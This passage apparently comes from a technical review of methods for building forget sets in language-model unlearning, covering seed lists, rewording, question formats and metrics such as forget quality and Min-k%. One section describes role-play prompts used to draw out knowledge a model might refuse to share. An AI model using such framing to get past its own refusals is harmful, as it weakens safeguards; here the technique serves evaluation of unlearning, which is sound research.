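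This way of dividing a subject suits an academic field better than a story. One of the two published samples from the Harry Potter textbook discusses how healing spells relate to potions, and the other discusses the long separation of wizards and Muggles. Both treat the wizarding world as a field of study, and neither names a character or an event. A textbook could continue like this for many chapters without including basic plot facts, such as who killed Dumbledore.

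Repeatedly dividing a topic into subtopics can also drift away from the subject. One sample from the biosecurity textbook tells young readers that tea is a big part of daily life in many Asian cultures. A few plausible steps could lead there, for example from biosecurity to public health to health customs around the world.

### Flat lists of names

BiForget, Xu and colleagues' pipeline, uses a single-level list. The target model names characters, objects or concepts from the subject as seeds, six per round by default. The team tried values from 2 to 10 and found that the variety of the generated text levelled off at about six. They tested this only on Harry Potter. Varied text can still leave gaps, since six seeds may cover only a small part of the series.

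The paper is also unclear about how many seeds a full run uses. Its text describes new seeds in each round, but its pseudocode draws one batch at the start and reuses it throughout. If the pseudocode is right, the whole seed-guided part of the Harry Potter set grew from six items. It would be safer to draw new seeds every round and to show the model the ones it has already named.

Xu and colleagues publish three of their Harry Potter seeds. The most useful is "the Philosopher's Stone, the Elder Wand, and the Horcruxes", because there are definite facts about each object, such as who made it and what became of it. But one of the prompts that use the seeds specifies an answer of two or three sentences, which leaves at most one sentence per object, so the three would work better as separate seeds.

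The seed "Harry Potter, and his friends Hermione Granger and Ron Weasley" names characters who appear in most of the story, but it is vague because it doesn't specify which facts about them to give. The seed about Voldemort and his followers, the Death Eaters, is vague in the same way. The passage published with it has three sentences, and all of them repeat the seed's information that Voldemort is a villain whose followers are called Death Eaters. A narrower seed, such as Voldemort's childhood in an orphanage, would have made the model add something new. One of the cybersecurity seeds, "the security of computer systems, networks, and sensitive information", is even worse because it only defines the field.

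Earlier unlearning research had used entity lists for a different purpose. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) gave GPT-4 random passages from the novels and asked it for expressions peculiar to them, with a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 terms, with "Hogwarts" replaced by "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" by "Skyball". They substituted the generic terms into the novels, recorded which words the original model predicted next, and trained the model to make those predictions on the original text, so that "Harry Potter studies" would be followed by an ordinary school subject instead of magic.

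The method also adjusted the model's predictions using a copy trained further on the novels. Without the dictionary, this adjustment failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are". The dictionary alone could remove as much knowledge as the full method, but the model did worse on general benchmarks.

Because GPT-4 took the terms from the text, the dictionary could include details that a model would rarely mention from memory. Even so, the unlearned model kept some knowledge, and it named Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that such leaks came from material their training text did not cover, such as pages about merchandise or the theme park. That text already included a million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries alongside the novels. Since Hogwarts was in the dictionary, a missing term can't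 explain the leak. The training text may instead have had too few passages that mention Hogwarts under a general topic like fictional schools. A seed list could cover such topics with items like "Hogwarts among other schools in fiction". *The Boy Who Survived: Removing Harry Potter from an LLM is harder than reported* (2024) responds to this work.

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, take their list from the target model's answers. They ask the model questions released with the RWKU benchmark and have GPT-4 extract names and concepts that describe the person to be forgotten. After a manual check, they keep the 50 most descriptive. Training then rewards the model for answers that contain none of the 50. The model can therefore keep using a name missing from the list without losing reward, while a common word on the list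 would lower the reward for harmless answers.

Lists of names tend to miss facts that aren't tied to a name. MAGE builds its list from items that recur in the target model's answers. It recovered the birth years, genres, awards and book titles that DirectQA had missed in TOFU's profiles, but it missed the authors' gender and their parents' jobs. Pairing each person's name with a short list of attributes, such as family, education and occupation, helps cover such facts. Eldan and Russinovich warn that non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms than the novels they studied and often conveys ideas. For such texts, a hierarchy of subtopics is a better starting point, with names added at the lowest level.

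### What the levels add

Zhu and colleagues tested their hierarchy by removing one level at a time. They measured the variety of the text with Self-BLEU, which is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams, meaning runs of $n$ consecutive words, also occur in a group of reference texts. For example, "Harry Potter is a young wizard" contains five two-word runs, and three of them also occur in "Harry Potter is a famous wizard". BLEU combines such shares for several values of $n$ into a number between 0 and 1. Self-BLEU scores every sample $s$ in a set $S$ against all the others and takes the average:

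$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}\left(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}\right)$$

A higher score means more repetition and less variety. Xu and colleagues object that the score measures only shared wording, so two passages that state the same fact in different words look diverse.

The utilities in the table are averages over two target models and three unlearning methods.

| Levels kept | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility | Harry Potter: Self-BLEU | Harry Potter: utility |
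|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.758 | 17.83 | 0.811 | 17.33 | 0.778 | 28.05 |
| Subdomains and audiences | 0.880 | 13.50 | 0.880 | 17.38 | not tested | not tested |
| Subdomains only | 0.899 | 12.71 | 0.903 | 17.80 | not tested | not tested |
| None | 0.930 | 14.17 | 0.930 | 16.93 | 0.913 | 21.67 |

Repetition rose with every level removed. If the team scored whole chapters, part of the increase may come from the size of the reduced versions, which had 5,000 chapters instead of 4,000 and so gave each sample more text to match. But repetition rose most when the team removed the bullet points, and utility for biosecurity also fell most at that step. The audience levels contributed much less. This suggests putting most of the effort into concrete items, although the team always removed the bullet points first and never tested bullet points without the other levels.

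The effect on unlearning is less regular. In biosecurity, utility fell from 17.83 to 12.71, then recovered slightly when the subdomains were also removed. The average also hides differences between methods. With representation misdirection (RMU), both target models did better with no levels at all. Mistral rose from 22.41 to 26.77 and Llama-3 from 15.54 to 20.29. With representation rerouting (RR), Llama-3 dropped from 21.39 to 5.00 because it still answered 64% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 38% after the full textbook. Without this run, the biosecurity average would fall only from 17.1 to 16.0. RMU may need less variety because all forget text shares one random target, but the experiment doesn't test that.

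In cybersecurity, the hierarchy made almost no difference to utility on average, although removing its levels increased repetition there too. More varied wording is evidently not enough to improve unlearning.

The Harry Potter results provide the best evidence for the hierarchy. All six combinations of model and method scored lower without it, though one by less than a tenth of a point. However, two of the six results for the full textbook repeat the test scores reported for the novels' own text, and those scores don't produce the utilities printed beside them. Without these two combinations, there is still a fall from 29.9 to 23.0. The team compared the full hierarchy only with no hierarchy, so the results don't show which level helped.

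### How fine the list should be

A seed is about the right size when a short answer can cover most of what the target model has learned about it. "Hogwarts" is too broad, and "the four houses of Hogwarts" is about right. If the seeds are much narrower, the model may generate false facts about minor characters it hasn't learned about.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much the model has learned about the subject. MAGE queries the target model about one item at a time, and the number of rounds roughly equals the number of items it finds. It took an average of 88 rounds for a famous person in RWKU and 14 for a fictitious author in TOFU. A series of novels with hundreds of named characters presumably needs far more than either.

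Asking the same question repeatedly also helps weed out invented items. Li and colleagues ask each question ten times and keep a name only if it appears in at least two of the answers for RWKU, or three for TOFU. This filter may remove an obscure fact that the model has learned but produces only once, so it is better to check rare items individually than to discard them all.

### Finding what is missing

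*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a score for omissions called Knowledge Coverage. It takes each question-answer pair $t$ in a complete target set $T$, finds the most similar pair $f$ in the forget set $F$, and averages the similarities:

$$KC(F, T) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\; \max_{f \in F}\; \text{BERTScore}(t, f)$$

BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words, so a paraphrase can still score well. The low-scoring pairs in $T$ show where the list has gaps. When Li and colleagues relaxed their requirement that the forget set cover at least 90% of what MAGE had found, forgetting became weaker, while knowledge about related people changed little.

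A real request comes without a complete target set. An outside checklist, such as the chapter titles of the novels or the index of a fan encyclopedia, can partly substitute for one. So can combining lists compiled by different methods. Li and colleagues compared the 50 most frequent names in forget sets that different methods had produced for the same famous people and found little overlap, so one method's list may include names that another misses.

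Two lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many characters both have missed, as ecologists do when they estimate animal populations. If one list has 60 characters, the other has 50 and they share 40, the estimated total is $60 \times 50 / 40 = 75$. The combined list has 70, so about five are still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but famous characters are more likely to appear on both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

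Some facts belong on the list because the model can use them to infer the facts it is meant to forget. To make a model forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings, it may also be necessary to remove the fact that Molly Weasley is the mother of both. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-27B with two forget sets of 236 examples each, one of which included supporting facts chosen to prevent such inferences. Including them improved forgetting with all five unlearning methods, in one case from 0.716 to 0.883 on the paper's effectiveness score. But the score for nearby knowledge fell every time, from 0.857 to 0.745 under plain gradient ascent. Supporting facts should therefore go on the list only when the model could otherwise infer the target fact.

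### Removing seeds that reach too far

Jin and colleagues chose people as the targets in RWKU partly because a named entity gives unlearning a clear boundary. But names can also have meanings outside the target text. The Philosopher's Stone was a legend of alchemy long before it appeared in Harry Potter, and King's Cross is a real railway station. Each seed can be tested by considering what a model trained without the novels could answer about it. Such a model could answer nothing about Quidditch, so that seed can stay as it is. It could answer many questions about alchemy, so the prompt should ask specifically about the stone in the novels. A seed should be removed if a model trained without the source text could produce everything the seed is likely to elicit, as with the tea customs in the biosecurity textbook.

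A language model can do much of this sorting. To find knowledge that unlearning should preserve, Jin and colleagues collected the links on each famous person's Wikipedia page and filtered them using popularity and GPT-4. The same procedure could sort candidate seeds, with a person checking the doubtful ones.

The rejected seeds are still useful because they show where accidental damage is likely and can supply the retain set. MAGE similarly generates questions about people closely related to the target, such as Ed Sheeran when the target is Taylor Swift. When Li and colleagues replaced these questions with Wikipedia-based data, the score for related knowledge fell from 0.584 to 0.564 with one unlearning method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another, while forgetting hardly changed. The benefit is small, but collecting the names takes no extra work once the list exists.

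## Writing questions, answers and passages about each item

After listing the seeds, developers have the generator write about each one. The text can be short questions and answers, passages of a few sentences, or textbook chapters. The format matters because a model can stop answering one kind of question about a fact and still reveal the fact when asked another way.

### One seed in three formats

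The seed "the Elder Wand" refers to an exceptionally powerful wand in the Harry Potter novels. A question-and-answer pair, such as "From whom did Dumbledore win the Elder Wand?" and "Gellert Grindelwald", isolates one fact about it. If training computes the loss on the answer alone, as Maini and colleagues do in TOFU, nearly all of the update concerns the unwanted fact. But each pair covers very little, so the forget set needs many of them.

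A passage can combine several facts: "Dumbledore won the Elder Wand from Grindelwald. It later answered to Draco Malfoy, who had disarmed Dumbledore, and then to Harry, who had overpowered Draco." This passage also connects the facts by showing that the wand's loyalty passes to whoever defeats its owner. But training the model to unlearn the whole passage lowers the probability of ordinary words such as "later" and "then", which the model should keep using.

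BiForget generates its passages by asking questions. Xu and colleagues print one template, which for this seed becomes "What is the significance of the Elder Wand in the context of Harry Potter?" The prompt specifies two or three sentences with no labels, so the text added to the forget set is a short passage without the question. The pipeline also uses "information-synthesis" templates, but the paper gives no example of one. A question about "significance" invites a general answer, such as that the wand is the most powerful ever made. Separate questions about who made it, who owned it and what became of it would bring out more facts.

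The textbook method of Zhu and colleagues produces much longer text. They describe GPT-4o-mini in the system prompt as a scholar with more than 20 years of experience in the domain. Their chapter prompt gives a subdomain, an audience and a bullet point, with an instruction to write a self-contained chapter that suits the audience. For the Elder Wand, the bullet point might be "How a wand's loyalty passes to a new owner". They then split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest, an average of five per chapter.

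Selecting by length removes headings and filler such as "Let's find out!", but it also removes short, direct statements. It would drop "Draco disarmed Dumbledore" and keep a long sentence about the ethics of magic. The rule probably also favours chapters for older readers, which tend to have longer sentences. It would be safer to keep sentences that mention a seed or another distinctive name, whatever their length.

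The pieces of text described as "sentences" were probably short paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues print the first 256 characters of six examples, and each excerpt contains at least two sentences. Anyone reproducing the method should check the length in the released dataset, because a single sentence taken out of its chapter may not make clear which wand or wizard it is about.

### BiForget's first stage

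BiForget's first stage inserts each seed into a template and has the target model answer at a sampling temperature of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2. Temperature controls how often a model chooses words other than its favourite. If $z_w$ is the score the model gives to the word $w$, the probability of choosing that word at temperature $T$ is

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

If the scores of the two leading candidates for the next token differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 28 times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.6, but only about 5 times as likely at 1.2. At low temperatures the model therefore states a fact in its usual way, while high temperatures produce less common wordings and more mistakes.

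A filter then keeps only the text that belongs to the subject. Xu and colleagues don't explain how their filter works, but a language model can do this with a short prompt. To build one of their baselines, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer "True" or "False" when asked whether a research paper fell within a given domain. Such a filter checks only the topic, so it wouldn't remove repeated sentences or false statements, such as one that Ron made the Elder Wand.

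The last step is to decide when to stop. After each batch of new samples, BiForget measures how varied the collection has become. An encoder called SimCSE turns each text $x_i$ into a list of numbers $\mathbf{h}(x_i)$, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. For a collection $\Omega$ of $n$ texts, the score is the average distance over all pairs:

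$$Dist(\Omega) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le n} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}(x_i), \mathbf{h}(x_j)\big)\Big)$$

If the score has changed by less than 0.001 since the last check, the stage ends.

A small invented case shows how the rule behaves. Suppose the target model writes equally often about Quidditch and about potions, and never about anything else. Two texts on the same topic are 0.2 apart, and two texts on different topics are 0.6 apart. With $m$ texts on each topic, $m^2$ of the $m(2m-1)$ pairs mix the topics, so

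$$Dist(\Omega) = 0.2 + 0.4 \times \frac{m}{2m-1}$$

| Texts collected | Average distance | Change since the last check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40202 | – |
| 200 | 0.40101 | 0.00102 |
| 300 | 0.40067 | 0.00034 |

The change at 200 texts is just above the threshold, so the model continues. It stops at 300 texts, and the collection contains nothing about the Elder Wand, Voldemort or the rest of the plot.

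For any generator that keeps drawing from the same range of texts, the average likewise approaches the expected distance between two random outputs as samples accumulate, no matter which subtopics the outputs leave out. If the model in the example had written equally often about a third topic, also 0.6 from the others, the average would have settled near 0.467 instead of 0.4. But the rule depends only on the change in the score, and nobody knows in advance what score complete coverage would give. A stable average therefore shows that more samples from the same prompts would add little variety, but not that the forget set covers the subject.

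The rule can even miss a new topic. If the collection already had 3,000 texts, adding one on a third topic would change the average by only about 0.0001.

Xu and colleagues give the threshold for the rule but not the batch size, which matters because small batches change the average less and so trigger the rule sooner. In the pseudocode, passing the test ends only the current round of seeds, but in the paper's text it ends the synthesis. One way to avoid both problems is to apply the rule to each seed separately. For example, when the text about the Elder Wand stops becoming more varied, the generator moves to the next seed, and it finishes only after the last one.

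### Rewording single statements

For an instance-level request, BiForget prompts the target model to rewrite each statement "from a different perspective or writing style while preserving its meaning" and keeps both the original and the new version in the forget set. TOFU's smallest task covers two authors and 40 question-answer pairs, so one round of rewording gives 80 items. Because rewording hardly changes the meaning, the average distance stabilizes almost immediately, and BiForget checks it only from the second round onwards.

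Rewording matters for TOFU because its questions and answers follow fixed patterns. Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for detailed, self-contained answers, and many of the answers repeat the question. For example, one question is about the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City" and repeats the date before giving the name, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

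Suppose such an answer has 20 tokens, with 4 in the author's name and 16 in wording repeated across answers about many authors. Raising the loss by 1 on each of the 16 tokens increases the average loss by 0.8, the same as raising it by 4 on each of the name's tokens. Gradient ascent can therefore reach a high loss without making the name much less likely. The repeated wording is also easier to suppress, because updates from questions about many authors make it less likely, while only the questions about one author do this to that author's name. The model may then fail to answer the original question because it can no longer produce the usual opening, but still give the name to someone who words the question differently.

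In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on TOFU by comparing the loss on template words in the answers with the loss on names. The ratio of template loss to name loss rose steadily during unlearning with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and SCRUB, which means the models were forgetting the template faster than the names.

They then had GPT-4o reword the questions in different ways and repeated the unlearning with gradient ascent. This time the ratio settled at about 1. To check that the wording had changed, they scored how similar the questions were, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into another. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the forget questions and name questions about other authors fell from 0.4513 to 0.2241.

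The model also forgot the names in fewer steps, which reduced the damage to other knowledge. For authors it was meant to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions, but still far below the value of about 0.98 before unlearning. Its general knowledge about the world barely changed. The forgetting was also harder to reverse. After ordinary unlearning, fine-tuning on name questions about other authors quickly brought the forgotten names back, but with the reworded questions, no names came back once gradient ascent had run for 50 steps.

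Some rewordings are more useful than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares types of rewording on models unlearned with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, and ranks them by how often each gives the correct answer a higher probability than a competing type does.

Questions with a modal verb, such as "Could you tell me where she was born?", won 77.7% of their comparisons before unlearning and 67.6% after, so unlearning did not create their advantage. The win rate rose from 54.5% to 58.8% for questions with subordinate clauses, and from 53.7% to 58.1% for changes of sentence type, such as turning a question into a command. Wordings whose win rates rose during unlearning are good candidates for the forget set, because unlearning on the original questions did less to suppress the answers to them.

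The prompt also has to tell the model to preserve the fact. If asked only for "a different perspective", a model could turn "Ron is 16 years old" into "Ron is a teenager", which loses the age. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a stricter prompt for TOFU. Llama-3.1-8B writes five versions of each question at a temperature of 0.9 and has to preserve all names, numbers and dates. Each training step uses one of the five at random. *SAUL* (2026) adds useful rules, such as copying no more than three consecutive words and never replacing a concept like genre with a related one. The experimenters applied those rules to test questions, which they kept out of training. Developers who use the rules for the forget set should also hold back some rewordings for testing.

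### Results on TOFU

Xu and colleagues compared TOFU's original forget sets with their reworded versions on Llama-3.1-8B. On the smallest split, which covers two authors, rewording raised the diversity score from 0.4354 to 0.5471. They judged the unlearning by forget quality, a measure from Maini and colleagues that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference.

The measure starts with a truth ratio for each question $q$ in the forget set. GPT-4 writes a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_5$ in a similar form. For a fictitious author who writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might say that she writes romance. The ratio is

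$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where the exponents adjust for the length of each answer. A model that knows the genre gives the correct answer a much higher probability, so its ratio is low. A model that never learned about the author has little reason to prefer the correct answer, so its ratio tends to be higher.

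A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the two models. Let $F_u(x)$ be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and $F_r(x)$ the same share for the reference. The test finds the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_u(x) - F_r(x) \right|$$

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the models. Unlearning aims for a high value, which means that the test doesn't detect one. A forget quality of 0.92 does not mean that the model has forgotten 92% of the facts.

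| Method | 2 authors: original | 2 authors: reworded | 10 authors: original | 10 authors: reworded | 20 authors: original | 20 authors: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
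| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent. Rewording improved forget quality in all 15 comparisons. It changed the models' general usefulness by at most 0.02, on a scale with a maximum of 1, except where gradient ascent had already destroyed that usefulness.

The size of the improvement varies widely. With OBLIVIATE on the smallest split, forget quality rose from 0.08 to 0.92, while with RMU it rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. These scores are p-values, which make the contrast look larger than it is. With 40 questions, 0.08 corresponds to a gap of about 0.28 between the two curves, and 0.92 to a gap of about 0.12, so OBLIVIATE's gap more than halved, which is a large improvement. RMU's improvement is negligible, because narrowing a gap of 0.15 by a single question out of 40 raises the p-value from about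 0.76 to 0.91, far more than the change that Xu and colleagues report.

The gains were smaller on the larger splits. Averaged over the five methods, the improvement was 0.23 with two authors, 0.09 with ten and 0.05 with twenty. Most of this decline comes from OBLIVIATE, since the average for the other four methods fell only from 0.08 to 0.07 and then 0.06. The gain in diversity also fell, from 0.112 to 0.054 and then 0.040. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewording helps less as the forget set grows, which makes sense because a set about twenty authors is more varied before any rewording.

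The test also becomes stricter as the number of questions grows. A gap of 0.15 gives a p-value of about 0.76 with 40 questions (the smallest split), 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. A method could therefore come equally close to the reference on every split and still appear to fail on the larger ones, so it is hard to compare gains between splits using p-values alone.

The results leave some doubt about whether rewording itself caused the improvement. BiForget's set has at least twice as many items as the original, so the same number of passes through the data trains the model on at least twice as many examples. A fair control would repeat each original question until the sets were the same size, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. The scores are also averages over five runs, so a few successful runs could lift an average from 0.00 to 0.07 while the rest still failed. OBLIVIATE's scores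 on the original data, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.81, follow no clear pattern, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

TOFU may also be a special case because its models learn each fact from a single wording. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning consistently works better on models that learned each fact from several paraphrases. A real model has usually been trained on many wordings of a well-known fact, so the benefit of rewording the forget set could be larger or smaller than it is for a TOFU model.

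### When the test has a different format

Rewording a question doesn't change its format. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether forgetting carries over to other formats. They built a benchmark about 200 famous people from the RWKU data and unlearned the first 100, one at a time, from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each person had more than 300 training samples in each format, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the results.

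The training format depended on the method. Gradient ascent and NPO used ordinary prose about the person. Refusal training used questions paired with replies such as "I don't have that information". Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another, used questions with a refusal as the preferred reply and the original answer as the rejected one.

The test had four formats. For Harry Potter, a direct question would be "Who killed Dumbledore?" and a fill-in-the-blank item would be "Dumbledore was killed by ___". A multiple-choice item would offer Snape as option B, and a spelling item would ask for the name one character at a time. The multiple-choice items covered the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank items, and the spelling items the same facts as the direct questions. The table shows how far the probability of the correct answer fell in Llama-3,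 as a percentage of its original value.

| Method | Training format | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Prose | 42.47 | 48.95 | 20.03 | 14.62 |
| NPO | Prose | 46.81 | 53.37 | 19.63 | 17.33 |
| Refusal training | Questions | 58.12 | 34.03 | 5.67 | 19.23 |
| DPO | Questions | 48.89 | 27.32 | 4.45 | 11.63 |

Refusal training had the strongest effect on direct questions, the format closest to its training data, and almost none on multiple choice. Training on prose worked about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but it also lost much of its effect in the other two formats. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the tokens involved. Training on prose makes "Snape" less likely after text about Dumbledore's death, but it doesn't make the letter "B" less likely, so a model that retains the answer can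 still choose that letter. Spelling the name out also uses different tokens from writing it normally.

On direct questions about facts the models should have kept, refusal training lowered the probability of the correct answer by 48.11%, nearly as much as for the targets. The model had mostly learned to refuse questions of that type. Gradient ascent lowered the same probability by only 8.43%.

Prose did not solve the problem on Mistral. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered its multiple-choice scores by only 3.04% and 3.50%. They lowered its spelling scores by 54.78% and 79.51%, but spelling scores on retained answers also fell, by 41.51% and 71.56%, because Mistral had largely lost the ability to spell out answers.

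None of these methods was trained on both prose and questions, so the figures can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the method. Multiple choice also has a higher floor than the other formats, because random guessing among four options gives the correct one a probability of about 25%. Measured from that floor, gradient ascent removed about 31% of Llama-3's advantage over guessing, rather than 20%, and refusal training removed about 9%, so the differences between formats are smaller but remain.

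Some of the gap between direct-question and multiple-choice results must come from the test formats themselves, because the gap also appears when there is no forget set. Ye and colleagues' own method, which doesn't need one, changes the model's parameters so that one person's name activates the model's knowledge about someone else. On Llama-3 it lowered direct-question scores by 71.47% but multiple-choice scores by only 24.50%.

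The format also mattered in other experiments, but by different amounts. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that forgetting dropped sharply when questions reworded the claims. True-or-false questions showed more forgetting than multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank ones. By contrast, in Zhu and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment, representation rerouting trained on textbook prose lowered multiple-choice accuracy to about the level of guessing. Rerouting may carry over to multiple-choice questions better than methods that lower the probability of particular words, because it acts on the model's activations when the model processes text about the subject.

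### Mixing formats in one forget set

None of these experiments compares a mixed forget set with a single-format set of the same size, so the evidence for mixing formats is indirect. It is strongest for methods that lower the probability of particular answers, such as gradient ascent and NPO. For the Elder Wand, the forget set could include a passage about its owners, several differently worded questions about each owner, and a few sentences that end with the owner's name. The passage would cover how the facts connect, and the shorter items would concentrate the training on the names.

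Refusal training needs more varied prompts, because otherwise the model learns to refuse only one type of question. It also needs retain data in the same formats. If every multiple-choice question in training is about Harry Potter and ends in a refusal, the model may start to refuse multiple-choice questions in general. Questions about other novels, with ordinary answers, help it distinguish the subject from the format.

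Multiple-choice items are risky with gradient ascent and NPO. If the correct option is always B, the model can learn to avoid that letter. Shuffling the options prevents this, but lowering the probability of the correct option can still train the model to avoid the right answer, which requires it to retain that answer. Accuracy well below 25% on a four-choice test would be a sign of this. A better target is equal probability for all four options, which is how a model never trained on the novels should behave on average.

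## Drawing out knowledge that direct questions miss

A direct question sometimes misses implicit knowledge because safety training makes the model refuse to answer, but more often because the question lacks the cues that would help the model recall the fact. For adversarial probing, BiForget uses role-play and a likelihood filter, Reveal-and-Release uses an automated search for better instructions, and CONFS uses follow-up questions.

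### Why a stored fact may not come out

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often recall fails, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there.

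GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The definitions widen this gap, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it succeeds on either storage task, but counts as recalling it only if it succeeds on all four questions.

The models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. Reversed questions were harder to answer than direct ones, but not when the models could choose from a list. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

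This suggests some simple additions to a generator's prompts. For Harry Potter, a developer could ask both "Who gave Harry the Firebolt?" and "What broomstick did Sirius give Harry?", put a short plot summary before each question, and let the model reason before answering. The published prompts of BiForget and CONFS ask for only the answer, so they don't benefit from reasoning.

Some knowledge may not come out however often someone asks. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$, it is

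$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. The classifier measured 40% more knowledge on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

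In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Asking the model more times would probably not add such an answer to the forget set. The classifier learned from other questions about the same four relations, such as who wrote a book, so some of its success may come from recognising plausible answers. Even so, a forget set made entirely from a model's outputs will probably miss some of the model's knowledge.

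### BiForget's role-play and likelihood filter

After the seed-guided first stage, BiForget's second stage adds up to 1,000 texts from role-play prompts and up to 1,000 question-answer pairs that pass a likelihood filter. The role-play prompts put the request in an invented scene in the hope that the model will answer more freely.

In Xu and colleagues' pseudocode, both prompt templates receive only the subject's name and none of the seeds, so the model gets the same broad request many times. This favours the best-known characters and events, which the first stage has probably already covered. Inserting a different seed into each prompt would be an easy improvement.

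Role-play is also better suited to knowledge that a model refuses to share than to knowledge it can't recall. Questions about Harry Potter are unlikely to trigger refusals. In the published Harry Potter example, Harry negotiates a contract with a villain who comes from the prompt, not the novels. Apart from Harry's name, the passage contains nothing recognisable from the books. The biosecurity example is also mostly a villain's speech.

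Xu and colleagues don't report how common such passages are. A filter that checks only the subject would keep them because they mention Harry. Unlearning them would push the model away from ordinary storytelling, and unlearning the invented details could do the same kind of damage as unlearning other facts the model never learned. A developer could have the model restate each response as a list of facts about the novels, then discard any that mention the invented scene.

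The likelihood filter uses a score from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while text from its training data contains fewer of them. The score therefore ignores most of the text and averages only the least likely tokens. If $S_k$ contains the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

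$$\text{Min-}k\%(x) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

BiForget sets $k$ to 20 and keeps a pair if its score exceeds 0.3. No text could pass this threshold under the formula as written, because a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. Xu and colleagues must have used another scale, but they don't specify which.

One possibility is to take the exponential of the score, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. In a ten-token text, the filter considers the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.25 and 0.40, the average logarithm is

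$$\frac{\ln 0.25 + \ln 0.40}{2} \approx -1.15$$

and its exponential is about 0.32, so the text passes. The table compares this scale with a plain average of the probabilities.

| Two lowest probabilities | Average logarithm | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.40 | −1.15 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 and 0.60 | −1.41 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

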